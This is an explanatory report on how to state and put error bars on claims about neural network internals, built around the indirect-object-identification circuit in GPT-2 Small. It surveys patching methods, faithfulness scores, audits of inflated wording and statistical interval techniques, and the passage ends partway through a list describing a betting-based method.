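# Measuring and tracking confidence in claims about neural network internals

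## What a claim about a network's internals asserts and what can be uncertain about it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose settings, called weights, are learned from data rather than set by a programmer. Researchers can read every weight and intermediate number exactly, but to find out which ones matter for a given behaviour, they have to change something inside the network and see what happens to the output. The result is a mechanistic claim, a statement that specific internal parts produce a behaviour in a specific way.

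Studies usually summarize the evidence for a claim about a network's internals in a single score, for instance that a certain group of parts recovers 87% of the network's performance on a task. This score is different from the confidence the claim deserves, which depends on what the score measures, how the score could be wrong, and whether other explanations would have scored just as well.

### The running example

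The best-known case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model with about 124 million weights. The model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities.

The task is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. The team generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 Small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

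GPT-2 Small has 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A head "attends" to a position when it draws heavily on information from that position. Each layer also has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. The numbers the model computes while processing a text are its activations, which change with every input, while its weights stay the same.

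A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that, according to the researchers, carries out a behaviour. The IOI circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John" and detect that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads pass this information to the end of the sentence, where they reduce the Name Mover Heads' attention to "John". The Name Mover Heads then copy the name they attend to, "Mary", into the output. Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads provide another way to detect the repetition. Two Negative Name Mover Heads make the right answer less likely, for reasons the team could only guess at, and eight Backup Name Mover Heads take over if someone disables the regular ones.

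This claim asserts that these heads matter, that together they do most of the task, and that each group does the particular job in its description. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation yields the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps match the model's own. Most published scores measure outputs. The account of duplicate detection and name copying describes intermediate steps, so it needs further support, such as the finding by Wang and colleagues that a Name Mover writes a name into the output more strongly the more it attends to that name.

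### Reading activations and changing them

Two common tools read activations without changing them. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recover some property from activations. For IOI, a probe might predict from the activations at the last word which of the two names occurred twice. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that represents activations using a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature has a recognisable meaning. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used sparse features to audit GPT-2 Small on IOI prompts, where the model was right 79.7% of the time. That is well below 99.3%, so even the claim that GPT-2 Small can do the task depends on the prompts and the scoring.

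A probe or an SAE can show that information is present. To show that the network uses it, researchers intervene.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest version sets the output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the output's usual average. Wang and colleagues therefore used mean ablation, replacing a head's output with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. They tested the circuit by ablating every head outside it. The gap in average performance between the model and the circuit was 0.46, on a scale where the whole model scores 3.56, which gives the figure of 87%. This kind of score is called faithfulness, and it measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour under a stated test.

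Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the network into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs: one on a clean prompt, one on a corrupted prompt that calls for a different answer, and one on the corrupted prompt with a chosen activation replaced by its value from the clean run. Path patching is a finer variant in which the copied value reaches only selected downstream components.

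*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that pasting clean values into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while pasting corrupted values into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results, so the direction of copying matters. If either of two heads can do a job alone, disabling one barely changes the output, and the Backup Name Movers create this situation. Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the three Name Movers when they patched heads one at a time and scored by logits.

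### The logit difference and the recovery score

Most IOI experiments measure performance by the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. GPT-2 Small averages 3.56. Heimersheim and Nanda favour this measure because anything that raises both logits equally cancels out and the components' contributions roughly add up on the logit scale.

The following numbers are invented. The corrupted prompt is the same sentence with "Mary" as the giver, which makes "John" the correct continuation. The logit difference is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" throughout.

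| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Corrupted prompt | 12 | 16 | −4 |
| Corrupted prompt, one head restored from the clean run | 13 | 15 | −2 |

The recovery score is the share of the distance between the corrupted and the clean run that the patch makes up:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (−2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 2/8 = 0.25

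A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean behaviour completely. In the example, the model still gives "John" the higher probability, so a count of right and wrong answers would have missed the effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can improve the logit difference just by damaging the model. In the table, a patch that left both names with equal logits would bring the difference to 0 and give a recovery score of 0.5 without restoring anything. Scores can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, since some heads reduce the logit difference. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, clips each score to the range from 0 to 1, which makes the statistics easier but changes the quantity being measured. For example, two prompts with recoveries of 0.7 and 1.3 average 1.0 before clipping and 0.85 after.

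### Three meanings of "confidence"

Suppose a researcher repeats the experiment on many prompts and reports an average recovery score of 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.28. The interval describes uncertainty about the average score, and the procedure used to compute it would capture the true average in 95% of repeated studies.

A credence is the probability a person assigns to the claim itself, for example 70% that this head copies names. Calculating the interval doesn't establish whether the experiment tests copying at all, so two researchers can accept the same interval but hold very different credences if one of them doubts that it does.

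The network's uncertainty about its own answers is outside the scope of this report. In the IOI task, GPT-2 Small gives the correct name an average probability of 49%, which is a fact about the model's output whether or not anyone has examined its internals. The model's confidence is easy to confuse with the researchers' because the same word is used for both. Heimersheim and Nanda, for example, describe the logit difference as a measure of the model's confidence in one name over the other. Some studies, such as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), apply patching to the confidence that a model states in words. The stated confidence is then the behaviour to explain, and the researchers' confidence in their explanation still needs to be assessed separately.

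### Four ways a finding can fail

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions using the standard analysis of the time. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from that study and collects cases in which interpretability methods return plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its November 2026 version separates four kinds of failure, which have different remedies: estimation error, misspecification, non-identifiability, and a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim.

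#### Estimation error

A score measured on a finite number of prompts varies somewhat depending on which prompts are drawn. Asiaee measured the recovery of five IOI circuits of between 3 and 13 heads on 2,000 samples each. The averages ranged from 0.959 to 0.972, and the seven-head circuit scored slightly lower than the three-head one, at 0.959 against 0.964. The more conservative of Asiaee's two methods gives each average a margin of about 0.070 either way, which is much larger than that difference. The sharper method reduces the margin to about 0.005, but the two intervals still overlap.

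A margin of 0.005 covers only the random variation from sampling prompts and interventions, with the model, the list of heads and the scoring method held fixed, so the result can be less certain than the margin suggests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines estimation error more broadly, to include variation across training seeds, datasets and analysis settings, and the failure to correct for multiple comparisons.

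The training run is one example. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) searched for the smallest set of heads that reaches a score of 0.9 on IOI. In OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, that set has three heads, and no pair scores above 0.466. In five models of the same design that a Stanford project trained with different random seeds, the set has two heads. Because the result is the same in all five, the difference may come from the training data or recipe rather than the seed. Either way, running more prompts through OpenAI's model would not have revealed the difference.

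Selection is another source of uncertainty. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. If the effects of 144 heads were pure, normally distributed noise, about six or seven would still count as detected. In their experiments every detected head did belong to the published circuit, so the rule seems to have done little harm there. But an interval around the best of 144 candidates is too optimistic if it is computed as if there had been only one candidate, as Asiaee also cautions.

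More prompts therefore shrink one part of the estimation error towards zero, but they don't reduce the rest of that error or the other three failures.

#### Misspecification

A claim can be uncertain because even the best explanation of the kind the researchers allow fits badly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* measures this by the residual risk, the error that remains with that best explanation.

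Wang and colleagues tried to explain IOI in terms of attention heads and left the MLPs running in all their main experiments. In early tests, the model still performed well when they knocked out any single MLP after the first layer, but it could no longer do the task when they knocked out all of those MLPs together. So a claim that attention heads alone perform IOI would be misspecified, because no choice of heads could make it true. The published claim is narrower and leaves the contribution of the MLPs unexplained.

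A circuit can fail to match a model because it contains the wrong components or because circuits of that kind are the wrong form of explanation (misspecification), and the first problem is easily mistaken for the second. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the IOI circuit reproduces the model's mistakes as well as its successes. On a test set of 26,000 prompts with 225 errors, the circuit reproduced 14.2% of the errors. When the team restored 63 more combinations of head and position, that share rose to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Most of the mismatch therefore came from the choice of circuit. The remaining quarter of the errors may be beyond what circuits of attention heads can reproduce, or a better search might find a circuit that reproduces them.

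#### Non-identifiability

Sometimes several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, and no amount of additional data of the same kind would distinguish them. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Movers and found that its faithfulness was comparable to the full circuit's. From that test alone, a researcher cannot tell whether the backups belong to the mechanism.

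Removing heads from both the model and the circuit can break such a tie. Disabling the regular Name Movers lowers the model's performance by only 5%, because the backups compensate. The stripped-down circuit has no backups. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it stays similar to the model when the same heads are missing from both. The full circuit looked complete when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but a deliberate search for bad cases found sets whose removal made the model and circuit differ by as much as 3.09, against an original logit difference of 3.56. The stripped-down circuit did about as badly under that search. The full circuit is therefore better supported than the stripped-down one, but other circuits remain possible.

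The same problem arises with how heads combine. If an S-Inhibition head and a Name Mover each shift the logit difference, their effects might simply add, or there might be an extra effect that appears only when both heads change together. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove that for certain idealised connections, patching one head at a time gives identical results whether or not this extra effect exists. They then ran the combinations that this method leaves out on the real circuit. Changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, which suggests that the effects of this pair simply add. They treat the result as exploratory because their comparison with control heads remained unresolved.

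#### A mismatch between measurement and claim

A study can measure something precisely, with a good model and no known rival explanations, and still draw a conclusion about something it didn't measure. Probes are the standard example. If a probe can read the repeated name from the activations at the last word, the information is there, but the model may not use it to choose "Mary".

Circuit scores raise the same difficulty less obviously. Zhang and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 0.956 for the published IOI circuit under mean ablation, but in the same evaluation the circuit reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. Both figures can be right because the model errs on fewer than 1% of prompts, so its mistakes barely affect the average. The 0.956 supports a claim about how the model gets the answer right, but only weakly supports a claim to explain all of its behaviour on the task,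 including its mistakes.

The score also depends partly on the method. When Zhang and colleagues replaced activations outside the circuit with values from another prompt instead of averages, the same circuit scored 0.644. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue from results like this that the choice of ablation helps to define the task a circuit must perform. They also point out that Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. "The circuit is 95.6% faithful" is therefore incomplete without the intervention used, and an interval around 0.956, however wide, would not explain the drop to 0.644.

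Scope is another source of mismatch. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the IOI circuit on prompts that repeat the indirect object as well as the subject. The circuit did better than the full model on these prompts because ablation had cut the paths that the duplicate detectors needed to detect a second "Mary", so they detected only "John" as a repeated name. The full model has that information, and on these prompts it reuses all the components of the original circuit, with additional connections. A claim about which heads take part therefore holds fairly well on the new prompts, but the original circuit, as tested, does not describe how the model handles them.

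## Stating a claim so that a degree of confidence can attach to it

The claim "the IOI circuit finds the indirect object" is too vague to assign a probability to, because it doesn't specify what would make it false. The circuit might have to work on any English sentence or only on the study's 15 templates, and it might have to match the model's average score or each of its answers. It might also have to be the only circuit that does so. A researcher can fix this by naming an estimand, the exact quantity the study is meant to measure. The published number is then an estimate of that quantity, and readers can ask how far off it could be.

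### From a sentence to a quantity

A researcher who wants to turn "these heads do X" into an estimand has to fix five things. The behaviour is whatever the network does that needs explaining, such as preferring "Mary" to "John". The input distribution is the rule for drawing prompts. The intervention distribution is the rule for choosing the internal changes, including which parts to alter and what values to put there. The score turns each run into a number. Finally, the class of explanations is the range of candidates under consideration, for example all sets of attention heads. With these choices filled in from Wang and colleagues, the vague sentence becomes:

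> Suppose we run GPT-2 Small on sentences from the 15 IOI templates, filled in with random names, places and objects. For every attention head outside a given list of 26, we replace the output with its average over sentences from the same template that use three unrelated names. We leave the rest of the model running. The average logit difference between the indirect object and the subject will then be within 15% of the full model's.

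Wang and colleagues measured a gap of 13%, and a reader can now say how likely the claim is to survive a fresh sample of sentences. (The limit of 15% is arbitrary, and a real study should fix its limit before seeing the results.)

The new claim is much narrower than the old one. It covers only the sentences and the kind of ablation tested, and it could still be true if a different list of heads passed the same test. It also doesn't cover whether heads copy names or detect duplicates, and each of those claims needs its own estimand. To test whether the Name Mover Heads copy names, Wang and colleagues took the model's internal state at a name, after the first MLP, and calculated what a head would write to the output if it attended only to that name. The name was among the five highest logits in more than 95% of 1,000 samples for each of the three Name Movers, compared with less than 20% for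 an average head.

The copy score gives "copies" an exact meaning, but only under perfect attention. On actual IOI sentences, the Name Movers' average attention to the indirect object is 0.59. The score therefore shows that the heads can copy, but a patching experiment is needed to show that the model's answer depends on that copying.

Asiaee writes the estimand as an average:

θ = E[ Y(X, I) ]

X is an input from the input distribution, I is an intervention from the intervention distribution, Y is a score between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all possible draws of X and I.

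The IOI circuit's score depended on the kind of ablation, and the strength of an intervention can matter just as much. In one of Asiaee's experiments, a small network that classifies handwritten digits had a layer of 512 units, and a simplified version kept the 256 whose activations varied most. In both networks, Asiaee replaced the values of the same randomly chosen retained units with their values on another image, then checked whether the networks still named the same digit. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. The choice of score can matter too. In a separate test with a 50% chance of swapping, counting disagreements gave a fidelity of 0.674, while a score based on the networks' output probabilities gave 0.578. With milder swaps, the choice of score made no detectable difference.

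Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions, from weak to strong. This takes little extra effort and would make many headline scores easier to interpret, although it doesn't settle which interventions are relevant to the claim.

### Queries, explanations and discrepancy

Asiaee's formula evaluates one explanation at a time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has a more general scheme that also covers the competition between explanations. It defines an interpretability task by three choices, written (μ, ℰ, D):

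- μ is a distribution over queries, which are well-defined questions about the network, such as "what would the output be if this head's value were v?"
- ℰ is the set of explanations allowed, such as circuits or linear probes.
- D is the discrepancy, a measure of how far an explanation's answer is from the true one.

The risk of an explanation e is its average error over the queries:

L(e) = E[ D( q(C), Sₑ(q) ) ], with q drawn from μ

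C is the network and its input distribution, q(C) is the true answer to the query, and Sₑ(q) is the answer that follows from the explanation. The best explanation in ℰ is the one with the lowest risk.

The choice of μ can change which of two circuits has the lower risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that one circuit's answers are off by 0.02 on ordinary prompts and by 0.40 when someone has disabled a head. If 90% of the queries are ordinary prompts, its risk is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.058. If only half are, its risk is 0.21. A second circuit that is off by 0.10 on both kinds of query has a risk of 0.10 in either case, so it has the higher risk under the first μ and the lower risk under the second.

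Many existing measures fit this form. For probe accuracy, the queries involve no intervention, the allowed explanations are linear classifiers, and the discrepancy is the classification error. For circuit faithfulness, the allowed explanations are parts of the network, and the discrepancy is the difference between the full network's output and its output with everything outside the circuit ablated. Probe accuracy and circuit faithfulness therefore measure different things.

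Under this scheme, a researcher can still choose the three ingredients so that a favourite explanation comes out on top. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks only that researchers report the choice, so that readers can treat a short list of candidates as an assumption and not as a finding. It doesn't ask every paper to use the notation, and it exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. Even when a task is fully specified, several explanations may tie for the lowest risk, which is a separate problem that better specification can reveal but not solve.

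### Association, intervention and counterfactual

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims and evidence by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question, to catch mismatches between measurement and claim. Evidence from one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one. Their main example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request.

| Level | Question about refusal | What the evidence supports | What it doesn't support |
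|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations go along with refusal? | A classifier can read refusal from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them here alters refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work on new attacks |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, which change would have made it refuse? | On this run, that change would have produced a refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

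The difference between association and intervention is the difference between correlation and causation. Something computed in an earlier layer might affect both the activations and the refusal, in which case a probe would predict refusal well from activations that play no part in causing it. Replacing the activations and measuring the refusal rate rules this out. This test doesn't show that the model has no other way of producing refusals, or that the effect carries over to a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals).

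The counterfactual level is harder to specify. Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual has three steps: inferring the background factors from the observed run, changing the variable of interest, and recomputing the outcome with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary activation patching performs only the second step, the intervention, so most counterfactual statements in interpretability are really interventional.

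This seems too strict for raw activations. Asiaee points out that a network has no extra randomness inside it, so the input and the intervention together determine every activation and the output. A researcher can rerun the jailbroken prompt with one activation changed and see what the model would have produced. Joshi and colleagues' objection is stronger when the claim is about a concept. To test the counterfactual "If the model had registered that the request was harmful, it would have refused," a researcher would need to know which activations amount to registering harm, and what else would have been different if they had changed.

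The scheme is a useful check on wording, whatever one thinks of its third level. If patching head 9.6, one of the Name Movers, changes the answer, that supports the claim "intervening on this head changes the model's behaviour on these prompts" but not the claim "this head is the IOI mechanism".

### How published claims compare with their evidence

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how often interpretability papers use stronger language than their methods support. They rated 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026 twice on a scale from 1 to 3, once for the level of evidence the method can provide and once for the level the wording implies. Probing counts as level 1 and patching as level 2. "Correlates with" counts as level 1, "mediates" as level 2, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as level 3. A claim has a gap if its wording ranks above its method.

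Of the 185 claims that could have a gap, 53.5% did (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). Most of these were one level too high, typically a patching result presented as the discovery of a mechanism, while 12.4% of all claims were two levels too high. The average rate of gaps was highest for papers on circuit discovery, at 64%, and lowest for applied work, at 35%. Lack of space in abstracts doesn't seem to explain the gaps, because claims elsewhere in the papers had almost the same rate.

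The figure of 53.5% depends heavily on who rates the claims. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, made the main annotations under human oversight. When seven models, including Opus, rated all the claims again with a fixed prompt, their gap rates ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, with Opus at 41.9%. Agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, just short of the 0.6 standard that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. They also tried a more lenient rule that allows conventional phrases such as "the circuit", which lowered the main figure to 47.0%. They conclude that between 47% and 54% of the claims have inflated wording, but the spread between models suggests a wider range.

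The rules themselves are also open to some doubt. The rating guide puts "encodes" at level 3, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors, at the end of the same paper, treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. An author who followed the checklist and wrote "encodes" about a probing result would therefore get the largest possible gap under the guide. Hedges such as "may encode" also didn't lower a rating.

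Joshi and colleagues say they measured how a reader could interpret a paper's wording, not whether its findings are right. One of their examples is a paper with inflated wording whose results several groups have replicated. The study suggests that verbs are a poor guide to what an interpretability paper has established, and that readers should look up the method before deciding how much to believe.

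Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined whether papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a measured effect to support the causal conclusion. For activation patching, these include that the circuit covers all the pathways that matter, that the patch doesn't switch on a parallel pathway that is normally dormant, and that the score captures the behaviour in question.

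One coder searched the main texts of ten papers, including the IOI study. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them in passing. None contained what the coder considered a test that could refute the causal claim, and three had a partial sensitivity analysis of their conclusions. Five papers presented a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions this requires, and three more did so with caveats. The other two, both written mainly to criticise existing methods, distinguished the score from the causal claim.

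Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers. Again no paper had a dedicated section, and between 19 and 26 substituted a score for a causal argument, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. This larger audit adds less than it appears to, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and research area. A section of the main text can't show up in an abstract, so a count of 0 out of 30 was almost guaranteed. Agreement between the coders was also low, at 0.26 for whether a paper states assumptions and 0.43 for the substitution of scores, where 0 means chance. Lin and Liu take the low agreement as a sign that papers don't state their assumptions clearly, but an unclear coding rule would have the same effect.

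Lin and Liu's coding of the IOI study shows how much room their audit leaves for judgement. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads, and they introduced their completeness test with an example of two circuits running in parallel. The test was an attempt to refute their own account, and it partly succeeded. Yet Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the concern about parallel pathways, and the audit records no such test. Lin and Liu's complaint that the study has no explicit list of assumptions still holds.

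Both teams also chose their papers by hand, so neither set of percentages is an estimate for the whole field. Formal statements of assumptions are still plausibly rare, since the ten audited papers include some of the field's best-known work and none of them contains one.

### A norm for disclosing assumptions

Lin and Liu propose that interpretability papers follow a practice from econometrics, where a paper that claims a causal effect is expected to say early on what has to be true for the claim to follow. They want the major machine learning conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

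1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the strategy that is supposed to establish it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section of the main text, with the reasons for believing each one and the evidence for it.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test that could refute it, an analysis of what happens to the results if it is false, or a description of the finding that would count against it.
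5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the main assumptions fail.

For the IOI study, the abstract would say that the causal claim is based on patching and holds if the circuit is complete and no parallel pathway interferes. The main text would list these two assumptions and a third, that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Requirement 5 would matter most here, because what Wang and colleagues found when they searched for bad cases already casts doubt on the completeness assumption. Without that assumption, "the circuit for IOI" has to become something like "a set of heads that does most of the task when the other heads are held at their averages".

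Lin and Liu say the norm only asks authors to write down the assumptions their experiments already rely on, and doesn't impose any particular theory of causation. This is their reply to researchers who may find it premature for a young field. They accept that the section could turn into boilerplate, and they suggest that reviewers check whether the stated assumptions are substantive. The norm also applies only to papers that use causal language, so an author could easily avoid it by describing the same experiment in neutral terms and leaving readers to draw the causal conclusion.

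The norm would still help with confidence in a way that a bare score can't, because a reader who sees three assumptions can doubt one in particular and revise the claim if someone later tests that assumption. Papers would also need to state the estimand, since a paper could list every assumption without saying which prompts its claim covers.

### Whether an explanation only has to be useful

Some researchers think much of this effort is unnecessary. If a probe catches dangerous requests, or a steering vector (a direction added to the activations to change behaviour) reliably makes a model refuse them, it may not matter whether either one matches the model's real mechanism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the preceding year. The team now picks problems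 that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal.

This is a reasonable position, and someone who claims only that a probe is useful doesn't have to show that it is the single correct account of the model. But they still have to specify what the probe is useful for. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would do equally well on the proxy and then fail on the real goal. They point to probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which did worse when the data changed. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a reply that broadly supports the pragmatic turn, raises the related concern that the more researchers optimise a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the goal it stands for.

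*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the pragmatic outlook but argues that a test of usefulness, like any other test, can produce false discoveries if it has no comparison and no statement of uncertainty. The pragmatists already accept part of this, since they advise using new methods only after simple baselines such as prompting have failed.

Suppose a team reports that its probe is useful because it flagged 91 out of 100 harmful requests. To judge this claim, a reader needs to know the target, meaning which kinds of request the team tested and how many harmless ones the probe is allowed to flag by mistake. The reader also needs a baseline. If another model catches 88 when asked whether each request is harmful, the probe's lead of three could easily be luck in a sample of only 100. The claim that the probe is better therefore needs an error bar as much as any claim about a circuit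 does.

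## Putting error bars on a measured effect

The margin of error a score needs depends on how the researchers ran the study. Some fix the number of tests in advance, while others stop when the result looks good enough, search for failures, or pick the best of many candidates. Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF), released in July 2026, collects statistical methods for all of these situations and applies them to experiments that change a network's internals. Each method estimates an average of scores between 0 and 1.

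### A fixed number of tests

The simplest method uses an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If a researcher runs n independent tests, the true average lies within this distance of the observed average with probability at least 1 − δ:

margin = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

Here δ is the chance of error the researcher accepts, which is 0.05 for a 95% interval, and ln is the natural logarithm. Solving for n gives the number of tests needed for a chosen margin:

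n = ln(2/δ) / (2 × margin²)

At 95% confidence, ln(2/δ) is about 3.69, so a margin of ±0.05 requires 3.69/0.005, or about 740 tests. A margin of ±0.02 requires about 4,600.

Hoeffding's formula assumes nothing about the scores except their range, so it has to allow for the worst case, in which half of them are 0 and half are 1. Recovery scores that cluster around 0.97 vary far less than that. The usual textbook interval uses the standard deviation s of the scores and has a margin of 1.96 × s/√n. If s is 0.1, then 740 tests give a margin of about 0.007 instead of Hoeffding's 0.05. This interval is approximate and needs enough tests for the average to be roughly normally distributed. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language model evaluations and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average. The bootstrap is useful for repeating a whole circuit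 search on resampled data.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measured how far apart two faithfulness scores for the same circuit can be when only the test prompts are resampled. The median gap was 5.6 percentage points. On seven variants of the IOI task in GPT-2, the gap ranged from 3.1 to 9.6 points, so a circuit that beats another by two or three points on separate test sets may not be better.

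### When no test fails

Suppose a circuit gives the same answer as the full model in all 300 tests. The true failure rate could still be above 0. If it is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.01. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. In general, zero failures in n tests give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is close to −3. The approximation works well when n is above 30. Hoeffding's interval is loose when the scores don't vary, and its upper end for the same 300 tests would be about 8%.

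Medical researchers use the 3/n rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing drug studies, gives the rule but warns that observing zero events doesn't show a drug is harmless, and it tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the trials looked for harm. The same question applies to circuits. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, the IOI circuit kept behaving like the model, but a deliberate search found sets whose removal made the two behave differently. A bound from random tests limits how common such sets are under random sampling, but not how bad they are or how easily someone could find them.

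### Prompts that share a template

Hoeffding's formula, the textbook interval and the 3/n rule all assume independent tests. The IOI prompts come from only 15 templates, and prompts from the same template share their word order. If a circuit does badly on one prompt because of its word order, it will probably do badly on the others from that template too.

Whether it matters that prompts share templates depends on the claim. If the claim covers only sentences from these 15 templates, a researcher who picks a template and names at random for every prompt has independent draws from the right population, and the error-bar formulas hold. If the claim covers sentences of this kind in general, the templates are themselves a sample of only 15, and another thousand prompts from them would add little information about how the circuit handles a new template.

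Clustered standard errors account for this. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, and a 95% margin is about 1.96 times as large. Evan Miller gives the formula:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all pairs of different prompts i and j from the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If scores for prompts from one template tend to lie on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the clustered error is larger than the ordinary one. If prompts within a template are no more alike than other prompts, the sum is close to zero. In real evaluations of Anthropic models, Miller found that the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for a test with many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times for a set of maths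 problems translated into several languages.

For clusters of equal size m, the error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between scores in the same cluster. Take 1,500 IOI prompts with 100 per template. If ρ is only 0.1, the factor is √10.9, or 3.3, so a margin of 0.005 becomes 0.017 and the 1,500 prompts are equivalent to about 138 independent ones. If success depends entirely on the template, they are equivalent to 15. With zero failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would then be 18%, slightly below the 20% given by the 3/n rule, which is less accurate with so few tests.

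Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small when there are as few as 15 clusters. A more cautious researcher could average the scores within each template and apply Hoeffding's formula to the 15 averages, but the margin would be 0.35, which is too wide to be very useful. It is better to write more templates. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026), which had only three main families of natural prompts, notes that statistical power depends more on the number of independent families and random seeds than on the number of similar prompts. It recommends reporting the result for the worst family and the results with each family left out in turn.

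### Checking results during the run

A researcher may check the results after 100, 500 and 1,000 tests and stop once the score is high enough. This invalidates a confidence interval designed for a fixed sample size, because each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. If someone checks a 95% interval of this kind at ten equally spaced points, the chance that at least one of the ten misses is about 19%.

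A confidence sequence solves this by giving an interval after every test, built so that all of them together contain the true average with 95% probability. The researcher can then stop at any time for any reason. In the simplest construction, the researcher divides the accepted chance of error among all possible looks, with this share for the look after test n:

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

The shares add up to δ even if the study never ends. Putting δₙ in place of δ in Hoeffding's formula gives the margin after n tests. After 2,000 tests, it is 0.070 instead of 0.030. With this method, being free to stop early raises the number of tests needed for a margin of 0.05 from 740 to about 4,200.

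Asiaee uses confidence sequences to certify claims. A researcher chooses a threshold, such as a recovery of at least 0.90, and keeps testing until the lower end of the confidence interval reaches it.

### Betting against candidate values

A method from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, usually gives much narrower intervals and still allows constant checking. It treats every possible value of the true average as a bet:

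1. Pick a candidate value m, such as 0.90, and start with an imaginary wealth of 1.
2. Before each test, choose a stake λ using only the results so far. A positive stake wins if the next score is above m, and a negative one wins if it is below.
3. Run the test and multiply the wealth by 1 + λ × (score − m).
4. If the wealth ever reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a 95% interval, rule out m.
5. Do the same for all other candidates between 0 and 1. The values that remain form the confidence set.

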